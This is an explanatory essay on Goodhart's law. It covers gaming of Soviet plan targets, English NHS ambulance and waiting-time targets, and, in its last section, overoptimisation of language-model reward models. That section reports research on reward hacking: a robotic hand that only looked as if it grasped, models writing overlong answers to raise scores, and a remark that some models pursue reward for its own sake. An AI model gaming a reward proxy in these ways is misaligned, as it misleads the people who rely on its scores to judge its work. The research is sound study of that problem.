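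Stalin had earlier tried to solve this problem by relying on a few specialised bodies to establish the truth, including the statistical agency and a party commission that investigated members' misconduct. Even the commission took an offender's political value into account. Its files for 1943 to 1962 contain only 101 complaints of plan fraud, of which it upheld 88. These figures understate how often managers cheated, because émigrés described small deceptions as routine, and people who reported their bosses often suffered retaliation.

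Nove argued that falsified reports might still leave growth figures roughly right. If managers exaggerate by 5% every year, reported output is too high, but its growth rate is still correct. Other scholars doubted that the exaggeration stayed constant, since managers have more need to cheat when planners set more ambitious targets. If they were right, reported growth would have been least reliable during campaigns to speed up growth.

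### When the indicator is a safety record

Freixas and colleagues note that ratchets also occur outside planned economies. In their examples, an efficient typist soon gets more work, a regulator may cut the price a firm can charge after the firm's costs fall, and a carmaker that shows it can make cleaner cars may face a stricter emissions standard.

If a regulator tells the operator of a self-driving fleet to have no more incidents each year than the year before, an operator that finds a way to halve its incidents has a reason to introduce the improvement slowly, because each year's count becomes the next year's limit. It could also drive faster or in worse weather until its incidents were just below the limit. The operator would appear to make steady progress and would miss no targets, while people suffered injuries it knew how to prevent. In a good year it might report borderline events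 that it would leave out in a bad one, much as Soviet managers kept some of their output in reserve.

Rare incidents pose a problem that tractor production does not, because a good year may be mostly luck. If incidents occur independently, a fleet that averages four a year will have one or none in about 9% of years. If the regulator then sets the limit at one, a fleet that is exactly as safe as before has a 91% chance of exceeding it the following year, so even honest operators would soon learn to fear an unusually quiet year.

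The regulator could instead base the limit on how much risk the public will accept. A good year would not change that limit, so the operator could improve without penalty, though it would have less reason to do better than the limit. But people may not know how safe a new technology, such as self-driving cars or advanced AI, can be. Hwang's model shows that the ratchet is strongest in this situation, because a superior who knows little about what is possible has to rely more on past performance.

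## English ambulance and hospital targets: threshold effects and output distortion

Bevan and Hood compared the management of English health care in the early 2000s to Soviet planning and called it "targets and terror". Scotland and Wales had the same kind of tax-funded National Health Service (NHS), also with a fast-growing budget, but their governments did not adopt the English regime. Researchers could therefore compare outcomes with and without it, which nobody could do for Soviet factories.

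### Star ratings

From 2001 to 2005 the government in England gave each hospital trust, the public body that runs one or more hospitals, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. It began rating ambulance services in 2002. Ratings were based on about 50 targets and indicators, but a few "key targets" mattered most, and six of the nine for hospitals concerned waiting times. Trusts with three stars were given more freedom from central control. The health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars in the first year the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. At one hospital with no stars, nurses asked for changing rooms because people accosted them in the street when they were in uniform.

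Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, argue that this shame made the system work. They cite a Wisconsin experiment that compared hospitals whose safety results went to the public with hospitals whose results went only to their managers. The hospitals with public results made much greater efforts to improve, although patients did not switch away from the bad ones. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that if nobody has a reason to game a rating, probably nobody takes it seriously. If they are right, designers cannot avoid gaming by making the consequences mild, and have to plan for it from the start.

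### Two kinds of damage

Bevan and Hood describe a *threshold effect*, in which results crowd around a target because providers below it are under pressure to improve and those above it have a perverse incentive to let their results slip back. A target can also reward a hospital whose patients wait longer overall. Suppose no patient may wait more than 12 months for an operation. A hospital that treats almost everyone within a month but leaves three people waiting for 13 months has missed the target, while a hospital that makes everyone wait 11 months has met it.

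Bevan and Hood define *output distortion* as meeting a target at the cost of significant things that aren't measured. Later in the same paper, they present falsified ambulance times as evidence of "distortion of reported output", alongside cases in which hospitals changed how they treated patients. This blurs the line between misreporting and distorted behaviour. Recording an eight-and-a-half-minute ambulance response as 7:59 doesn't delay the ambulance, but cancelling one patient's hospital appointment to make room for another may harm the first patient. The term is more useful if it covers only cases like the cancelled appointment.

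### Eight minutes

Ambulance services sorted emergency calls into three categories. Category A was for conditions that might be immediately life-threatening, and the target was to reach 75% of these calls within eight minutes. The main reason for the target was cardiac arrest. In one study of cardiac arrests in Scotland, only 6% of the patients whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital. The researchers estimated that responses in eight or five minutes would have raised this to between 8% and 10%.

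The government had set the target in 1996, but few services met it until it became part of the star ratings. Bevan and Hamblin report how the results changed:

| Year | Services meeting the category A target | Category A calls reached in 8 minutes (lowest to highest service) | Less urgent calls reached in 8 minutes (lowest to highest service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 3 of 32 | 42% to 87% | 35% to 82% |
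| 2002–03 | 17 of 31 | 67% to 86% | 32% to 82% |
| 2004–05 | 26 of 31 | 68% to 88% | 27% to 85% |

The last column covers less urgent calls, which are a useful comparison because the ratings contained no eight-minute target for them. Reported performance on these calls hardly changed, so services had not become faster at everything.

A service that reached fewer than 65% of category A calls in time would get no stars, and the slowest services improved greatly. Bevan and Hood interpret the overall pattern as a threshold effect, with services trying to reach 75% but not to exceed it. The table is better evidence that the target pushed slow services to improve than that it let fast ones slip back, since the highest figure stayed about the same instead of falling towards 75%. Some services allegedly reached the target by moving ambulances from the countryside into towns, where most calls came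 from. If so, they answered more calls in time overall but left rural patients waiting longer.

The Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate at the time, found that staff at one service had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to under the limit. It then examined the records of every English service. In unaltered records, the number of responses declines unevenly as response times lengthen, with no jump at eight minutes. The inspectors found signs of correction in about a third of services, the most blatant being a tall spike at exactly eight minutes. They estimated that corrections had improved a service's result by at most 6%, whereas performance had risen by up to 20%. Altered times therefore cannot explain most of the improvement in those services.

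The definition of a life-threatening call may have mattered more. Services decided for themselves what belonged in category A, and the share of emergency calls they put there ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Suppose a service receives 100 life-threatening calls and reaches 60 of them in time. If its staff then move 20 of the 40 late calls into a less urgent category, the share reached in time rises from 60% to 75%, even though no ambulance has gone faster and every recorded time is correct. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues did this, although the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once. A company has similar freedom if it decides which of its cars' near misses are serious enough to count.

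These problems outlasted the star ratings. In 2006, after whistle-blowers contacted the NHS counter-fraud service, an audit found that six of 31 ambulance services had recorded response times inaccurately. Some had started the clock late, and others had changed a call's urgency after the job to fit the response time. A separate audit in Wiltshire found that control room staff had altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had named Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and its leadership had changed at least twice since.

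### Four hours

Hospitals had to deal with patients in accident and emergency (A&E) departments within four hours. According to official figures, the share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. In 2004–05, the official share seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said their visit had lasted four hours or less.

Some of that 19-point gap may come from patients who misremembered or counted the time from a different moment. Auditors had also found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded the time. But the survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so patients also reported an improvement, though it was too small for hospitals to claim success.

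Surveys by the British Medical Association found that many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. A waiting ambulance cannot answer another call, so hospitals that met their four-hour target this way could make it harder for the ambulance service to reach people within eight minutes. Another target required emergency patients to get a bed within 12 hours of admission. Some staff met it by moving patients on trolleys into hallways and calling the trolleys beds.

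The four-hour A&E target distorted medical decisions but still benefited patients, so a peak at a time limit is not always a sign of harm. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the bunching of A&E visits around four hours to estimate the target's effects. The target cut affected patients' time in A&E by 21 minutes and their deaths by 14%. Doctors also gave more intensive treatment and admitted more people to hospital, perhaps partly because admission ended the wait. In their 2018 working paper, Gruber and colleagues compare patients with different conditions, and hospitals at busier and quieter times, and conclude that the shorter waits probably saved these lives, rather than the extra admissions. According to IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the cost per year of healthy life was about what the NHS normally accepts for a treatment.

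### The eye clinic and the multitask model

The clearest case of harm came from Bristol Eye Hospital, which had a target for how soon new patients got their first appointment. The hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost some or all of their sight over two years, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. The figure comes from a 2003 report by a committee of MPs. The committee's chair later complained in Parliament that news reports had turned tens of patients into hundreds and then thousands, and he apologised to the hospital's medical director (Hansard, 2004).

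The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Rewarding the measured tasks makes the worker do more of them, but it also gives the worker a reason to spend less time on the others, because that time could have earned a reward.

A small example shows how the result depends on the size of the reward. The staff of an eye clinic spend $a$ hours a day on new patients and $b$ hours on follow-ups. They care about their patients, and they value an hour of either task at 6 points even if nobody rewards them. Hours are tiring, and more so as they add up. An extra hour with new patients costs the staff $a + b/2$ points of fatigue, and an extra hour of follow-ups costs $b + a/2$. The government then adds a reward of $s$ points for each hour spent on new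 patients. Staff add hours to each task until the cost of one more equals what they get for it:

$$a + \tfrac{b}{2} = 6 + s \qquad\qquad b + \tfrac{a}{2} = 6$$

The solution is $a = 4 + \tfrac{4}{3}s$ and $b = 4 - \tfrac{2}{3}s$. Suppose also that the benefit to patients is $a \times b$. The two tasks multiply because diagnosing glaucoma does little good without monitoring, which can't happen until the disease is diagnosed.

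| Reward for new patients ($s$) | Hours on new patients | Hours on follow-ups | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The indicator improves with every increase in the reward. A small reward also helps patients, because staff work longer and cut follow-ups by only an hour. At 3 points, the benefit to patients returns to its original level, although staff work ten hours instead of eight. At 6 points, the clinic sees three times as many new patients as it did originally but gives none of them a follow-up.

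If follow-ups were as easy to measure, the government could reward both tasks and get more of each. But it might only be able to count appointments and not measure the outcome that matters, whether patients keep their sight. Staff would then have a reason to shorten appointments. Bevan and Hood conclude that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will remove the distortion. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) conclude in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* that the best reward for a public body with many tasks may be a very weak one.

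### Four situations behind a met target

All four of the possibilities that Bevan and Hood saw behind a met target occurred in England:

1. Real success: the London Ambulance Service went from reaching 40% of category A calls in time to 75.1% under a plan to improve the service.
2. Neglect of what the target left out: the follow-up appointments in Bristol.
3. Defeating the target's purpose: holding patients in ambulances made the wait inside A&E look short while sick people waited longer for a doctor.
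4. Hidden failure: the "corrected" ambulance times.

Bevan and Hood argue that to tell these apart, the government would have needed to know what sort of people ran each trust. Some managers are "saints", who report their own failures. One London trust twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the operations on its own initiative. Others are "honest triers", who neither advertise failures nor hide them. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but will game a target when they have a reason and an opportunity. A very few "rational maniacs" share none of those goals and manipulate data to conceal what they do.

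Managers can also move between groups. An honest trier who reports 64% and gets no stars may start gaming after seeing a neighbour with a comparable fleet report 75% and keep his job. Bevan and Hood reviewed studies in which between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target, and suspected that the star ratings were increasing that share.

### Comparisons with Scotland and Wales

None of this shows that the improvements were fake. At the end of March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned operation, according to official figures. In Scotland 10% of those on the list had waited that long, in Wales 16% and in Northern Ireland 22%.

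Propper and colleagues subtracted the change in Scottish waits after 2000 from the change in English waits over the same years, which removes whatever affected both countries. They found that the English regime cut the average wait by 13 days, and the wait at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, by 55 days. Planned admissions rose by 11%. Death rates within 30 days of admission did not get worse, and for heart attack patients they improved. An earlier paper by the same team, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), found that England did better than Scotland in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the advantage differed between the two.

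They also looked for a threshold effect but found no pile-up of patients just under the maximum wait. The government was lowering the maximum every year, from 18 months to six, which discouraged crowding because a patient left waiting just under one year's limit would exceed the next year's. The falling limit also caused little ratchet effect, because the government had announced the steps in advance and applied them to every hospital, whatever its past results.

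Propper and colleagues found one kind of manipulation. Hospitals could suspend patients who were not ready for surgery, which paused their recorded waiting time, or remove them from the list. Each quarter, hospitals under the most pressure from the target suspended about 70 more patients than those under the least, removed about 180 more, and admitted about 400 more. Some of the removals may have been overdue tidying of the lists. But the death rates cover only treated patients, so they would not reveal harm to patients who were removed from the list and never had the operation.

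In *Naming and shaming*, Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009) made a similar comparison with Wales, where hospitals that missed targets expected to receive extra money. They estimate that in a typical English hospital the 18-, 15- and 12-month targets eliminated waits longer than those limits. At first, hospitals did this partly by making other patients wait longer. More people waited between three and nine months, and the average wait in the first two years was up to a month longer than it would have been without this reshuffling. The effect had disappeared by the fourth year. They suggest that inspections helped to limit gaming, because inspectors had a good chance of noticing if a hospital's staff were neglecting everything except the waiting list.

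The Welsh ambulance service had the same eight-minute target as England's and classified calls in almost the same way. It reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time, and the Welsh government responded by lowering the target to 65% and then to 60%. According to a report quoted in LSE's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services*, Wales and Scotland had both adopted tougher hospital waiting-time targets by 2005, and waits fell there too. This makes it harder to attribute the English results to something particular to England.

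OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* summarises a later study by Graham Cookson and a co-author, which tested directly for output distortion using data from 161 English hospital trusts. Shorter average waits were associated with more patients returning to hospital within 28 days, which suggests that some hospitals had freed beds by sending people home too early. Shorter waits were also associated with larger improvements in patients' self-reported health. Cookson's explanation is that some hospitals cut waits by becoming more efficient and others by rushing. These associations do not prove that shorter waits caused either result, but they fit the multitask model, in which the same reward can do good or harm depending on how strongly the tasks compete.

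### Random monitoring and data audits

Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets but make them harder to game, partly by leaving trusts uncertain about exactly what inspectors would measure and when. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are working. A hospital that drafts in extra staff for a known measurement period could not do so if the period were chosen at random.

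Randomness can also protect neglected tasks. In the eye clinic, suppose the government has 3 points to give per hour and tosses a coin at the end of the year to decide whether to reward new patients or follow-ups. Staff who expect 1.5 points for each will spend five hours on each, and the benefit to patients rises to 25, compared with 16 when all 3 points go to new patients. The government still has to be able to measure follow-ups in case the coin selects them. Propper and colleagues think the waiting-time targets worked partly as a mission that staff could unite behind, and that hospitals had time to reorganise because they knew the targets years ahead. A random target would lose some of these benefits, because managers can't plan for a target they don't know.

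The other proposal was to fill what Bevan and Hood call the "audit hole". Trusts supplied much of the data that determined their own ratings, and nobody checked it systematically. When the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, visited 41 trusts in 2002, it found errors in at least one waiting-time indicator at 19 of them, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three. A year earlier, the National Audit Office had reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In five of the nine cases, the adjustments emerged only after pressure from outsiders.

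Regular audits would deal with the fourth situation, in which a trust has hidden a failure. They would not have helped the patients in Bristol, where the records of first appointments were accurate. Detection is also of little use without consequences, as Wiltshire showed. Bevan and Hood suspected that ministers preferred not to investigate too closely, because they too wanted to report success. For cases like Bristol, they recommended unannounced visits and conversations with staff, who often know what is going wrong and will tell an inspector.

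Bevan and Hamblin add that the government could have measured patient outcomes as well as response times. If an ambulance service reaches more cardiac arrest patients within eight minutes but its crews restart no more hearts, someone should ask how it achieved the faster times.

### Waiting times in 2025 and 2026

English hospitals and ambulance services now miss many of their targets. The government relaxed the four-hour emergency department target from 98% of patients to 95% in 2010, and *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* reports that hospitals nationally stopped meeting the 95% target after July 2015. Under the eight-minute ambulance target, controllers called back about a quarter of the crews sent to life-threatening calls before those crews arrived, according to BBC News' *How scrapping targets could help ambulances*. The NHS replaced that target in 2017 with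 a system meant to match the response to the patient's needs. Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* (2025) shows that services have consistently missed the new targets since early 2021.

Ambulances still queue outside hospitals. The Association of Ambulance Chief Executives' *National Ambulance Data to January 2025* (2025) reports that handing over a patient took an average of 39 minutes in January 2025. Unlike in the early 2000s, the NHS now measures this delay, so a hospital can no longer hide a wait by keeping patients in ambulances. The queues alone don't show that anyone is gaming the targets, because a hospital with no free beds will have them too.

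In Wales, the most urgent category of ambulance calls has widened. Nation.Cymru's *Ambulance target under review after being missed for four years* reports that the category's share of calls rose from 4–5% in 2015 to nearly 15% in 2024, which makes it hard to compare performance between years. Services had not met the category's target since July 2020, so if anyone widened it to improve the figures, the attempt failed.

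The standard for planned hospital care is that 92% of patients should wait no more than 18 weeks from referral to treatment. In July 2025 nearly 192,000 cases had been waiting over a year, according to a report by MPs summarised by the optometrists' association (AOP, 2025). The government set an interim target of 65% within 18 weeks by March 2026, which the NHS met, according to a ministerial answer on the UK Parliament website. Each trust also had to improve on its own current performance by at least 5% (Parallel Parliament, *Health Services*). This gives trusts some reason to fear a ratchet, in which better results now lead to harder targets later.

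Eye departments did better than average in March 2026, with 72.9% of patients waiting no more than 18 weeks from referral to treatment, up 4.6% in a year. That figure leaves out follow-up appointments. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists has asked the NHS in England to publish delays to these, as Wales does. Newmedica's *Championing Eye Health* also calls for this, though Newmedica is a private eye-care company that would gain business if the NHS sent more patients elsewhere. Publishing the delays may not be enough, since a report by the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found that waiting-time targets had led hospitals in Wales to put first appointments ahead of follow-ups regardless of clinical risk. More than twenty years after the Bristol case, the public still cannot tell from the 72.9% figure whether eye departments have become faster or have postponed follow-ups for patients who are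 already going blind.

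## Language-model reward scores and the four Goodhart variants

The careers of teachers, factory directors and hospital managers depended on their figures, but an indicator can also fail when nobody is trying to game it. Some of the best measurements of this come from training language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Researchers can repeat the same training with more or less pressure on the indicator and check each time what happened to the goal, which no government can do with its hospitals.

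### From human preferences to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Developers instead show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. They then train a second neural network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. It takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. In the usual set-up, the gap between two answers' scores gives the predicted chance that a person prefers the first:

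$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%.

Developers can use the scores in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if both models give every answer with the same probability, and grows as the new model more often gives answers that the original rarely gave.

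The reward score is only a proxy for what people want, for two reasons. The reward model has learned from a limited number of comparisons, so it may be wrong about answers unlike the ones compared. The comparisons may also differ from people's actual preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to look as if it was grasping a ball. For these reasons, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers not to rely on a high score, and to test the finished model with fresh human judgments, hostile prompts and safety tests.

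### Models of the four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model for each of their variants. In the regressional one, the proxy M is the goal G plus noise X. Suppose G and X are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an answer has a proxy score of 4, its expected quality is

$$E[G \mid M=4] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\times 4 = \frac{1}{1+1}\times 4 = 2$$

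Goal and noise have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of the 4. The same halving applies to best-of-n:

| Answers to choose from | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

A developer who treats the score as an accurate measure of quality will overestimate how good the chosen output is, and the error grows with n. Picking the output with the highest score is still the right choice, because a higher score always means higher expected quality.

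Someone who knows how the noise is distributed can correct for it. In this example, that means halving every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. *Embedded Agency* gives a case where the correction changes the ranking. Quality is again standard normal, but the noise is either +10 or −10 with equal probability. A score of 11 then almost certainly means a quality of 1, and a score of −8 almost certainly means a quality of 2, so the answer with the lower score is better. However, people seldom know the noise this well.

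The extremal variant comes in two forms. In the first, the learned relationship is too simple. Say that the quality of an answer x hundred words long is

$$G = x - \frac{x^2}{10}$$

and the reward model has only seen answers of up to 100 words. In that range the second term takes away at most a tenth, so the reward model may simply learn that quality equals x. Quality really peaks at 500 words, with a value of 2.5. At 1,000 words it is back to zero, and the reward model gives a score of 10.

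In the second form, the relationship itself changes at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *New paper*, a summary of the taxonomy from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), extends the basketball example to Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

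One defence is to optimise less hard. *Embedded Agency* describes a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction f of options from a source that people trust on average. If the average error across the whole source is at most c, the expected overestimate within the top fraction is at most c/f, since in the worst case all of the error is in that fraction. With an average error of 0.01 points, the expected overestimate is at most 1 point when choosing from the top 1%, and at most 10 points when choosing from the top 0.1%.

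Causal failures need someone to change the system, where the first two variants need only a choice among existing options. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds, which a school can illustrate:

- Shared cause: skill at taking tests helps pupils on two different exams, so each result predicts the other. If a teacher trains every pupil in that skill, it no longer separates strong pupils from weak ones, and the two results agree less.
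- Intermediary: learning affects the answers on the sheet, and the answers determine the score. Changing the answers raises the score and cuts its link with learning.
- Metric manipulation: someone changes the recorded score directly.

These failures are purely causal only if the person who interferes is also the one relying on the score. If a teacher interferes to impress the district, the failure belongs under the adversarial variant.

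Adversarial failures also come in more than one kind. In the kind that Manheim and Garrabrant consider closest to Campbell's law, a regulator selects on a score that contains an error, and an agent with other aims takes advantage of the error:

$$M_R = G_R + X \qquad\qquad M_A = G_A \times X$$

The regulator wants G_R and selects on M_R. The agent wants G_A, and favours options where both G_A and the error X are high. For example, a firm might supply answers to a website that publishes the ones a reward model scores highest. If the reward model scores long lists too highly and the firm puts its advertisements only in long lists, the website will unintentionally select the advertisements.

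In a *cobra effect*, the regulator's own reward gives the agent a reason to exploit the metric. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The agent may change something the regulator had assumed was fixed, as the breeders did, or may only select which cases the metric covers. For example, a school with a bonus for high average scores could admit children who already do well in tests.

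According to *Embedded Agency*, the variants tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A proxy that works well under light optimisation may therefore still fail under stronger optimisation, when the later variants appear.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, wanted to measure how far developers can optimise a language model against a reward model before its answers get worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language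 model from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

At first both scores rose. Then the gold score turned down while the proxy score kept climbing, a pattern called *overoptimisation*. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the original model, these formulas fit the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

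Here α sets the early gains and β sets how soon they run out. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, without a theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula gives a gold score that peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. For best-of-n, the KL distance is log n − (n−1)/n, so the score peaks at about 1,400 answers and returns to zero at about 200 billion. With 60,000 answers, it would still be 1.16. A developer who samples too many answers loses little because the KL distance grows so slowly with n. Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning, which in the experiment used far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement.

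Larger proxies and more data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. A larger language model started out better and gained less than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty did not improve the best gold score available at a given distance and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues suspected that other settings might give a different result.

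They also tried to match their curves to the four variants. If normally distributed noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, as in the table above. It eventually fell, so either the noise was of another kind or another variant was involved. They attributed the smaller early gains in the gold score to the regressional variant, and most of the later fall to the extremal one, because optimisation drives the language model towards answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They had seen an example of this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. The fall was gentler with larger proxies, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

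Gao and colleagues' causal example is less convincing. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and choosing longer answers then gains nothing. But best-of-n only selects among answers and doesn't change how the model writes. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, overlooking a shared cause during selection is a regressional or extremal failure rather than a causal one. Gao and colleagues expected the causal variant to look like the regressional one in their data. They did not expect adversarial failures from models this weak, but warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger ones. That warning matters more now that some models pursue reward for its own sake.

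### Heavy-tailed errors

The other possibility was that the error was *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of very large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Errors of ten standard deviations practically never occur under a normal distribution, but they do occur from time to time under a heavy-tailed one. When the error is heavy-tailed and the goal is not, an extremely high score most likely comes from an ordinary answer with a very large error.

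El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze how the effect of selection depends on the distribution of the error when the error is independent of the goal. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, harder selection improves the goal up to a point and then makes no difference. If the error follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the goal improves and then drops sharply, back to the average of options chosen at random. This can happen even when the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99; as a rough guide for power-law errors, selecting more tightly than the top 14% can then be harmful. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

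A KL penalty may not help. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward score's error is heavy-tailed, a model can get an enormous average score while staying almost identical to the original and being no more useful. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one answer in a billion. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average score at a KL distance of about 0.15, compared with 1.4 for best-of-10 selection. A model that gives one answer in 100,000 with an error above a million gains as much at a distance of 0.0003. If the errors were standard normal, giving answers with errors above 1,000 1% of the time would require a KL distance of about 5,000.

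The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would produce them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and mostly found scores that looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best one 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points for a KL distance of 13.

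This left the decline that Gao and colleagues saw unexplained, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not cause one. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in the proxies in that study probably depended on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

A small example shows how dependence can do this with perfectly normal errors. Half of a model's answers are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. The reward model is right on average about both, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. A developer keeps only the answers that score above a cutoff:

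| Cutoff | Share of kept answers that are good |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 0 | 63% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.5% |

Mild selection helps because good answers score higher on average. At high cutoffs, the larger errors on bad answers matter more than the one-point difference in quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when errors are normally distributed and their size depends on quality, best-of-n eventually selects whichever level of quality has the largest errors, even if choosing at random would give better answers.

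Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the outcomes into four cases, without assuming that errors are independent of the goal:

| Case | What happens as selection on the proxy gets harder |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Proxy and goal stay correlated among the top scores, and the goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation among the top scores fades to zero, but the goal still reaches its maximum |
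| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The example in which a score of 4 means a quality of 2 is a benign case, and the good and bad answers above are a strong one. These labels have changed since the 2024 paper. In that paper, an effect was strong if proxy and goal became negatively correlated among the top scores. Power-law errors that send the goal back to its average met that definition of strong but count only as weak under the new one.

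Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the outcome is benign even if the two are correlated. This is consistent with the table of good and bad answers, because a joint normal distribution rules out errors that are larger for bad answers than for good ones. They also construct a case in which large errors go with low quality and the goal falls to its minimum. Unexpectedly, the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which answers have the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

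### Experiments from 2026

Best-of-64 picks an answer from the top 1% of scores about half the time, so a reward model that is reliable on average can still fail on the answers it selects. Gui and colleagues tested how often such failures happen with real reward models. They used public data in which several language models had each given 32 answers to every question in mathematics, science, coding and other tasks, and the correct results were known. Stronger selection rarely made the answers worse, and all the failures were in coding tasks.

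Hiding the questions from one reward model also caused a failure. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, wrote 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none showed a clear decline in the share of correct selections as the number of candidates grew. When one of them, Tulu, saw only the answers, its selections were best with 4 candidates, and the share of correct answers was 6 percentage points lower with 256. Telling Tulu that the question was missing eliminated the clear decline.

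Even if a test finds no decline in quality, quality could still decline with more candidates than were tried. In one of their simulations, the errors had a tail only slightly heavier than a normal distribution's, and quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall back to the average. They advise taking some questions with known answers, checking whether the answers with the very highest scores are better than average, and limiting the number of candidates where they aren't. This worked on questions they had not used to set the limit, but it requires someone to know the right answers.

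Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach for each proxy. This peak grew roughly with the square root of log M. If it were exactly proportional, raising M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the peak by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, growth with log M fits about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Their theory also implies that developers should let the KL distance grow only about as fast as log M, because faster growth risks overoptimisation.

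The method of optimisation matters too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids the worst of the failure that Kwa and colleagues described, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. Best-of-n can only pick from answers that the model writes, so it cannot easily make a one-in-a-billion answer common.

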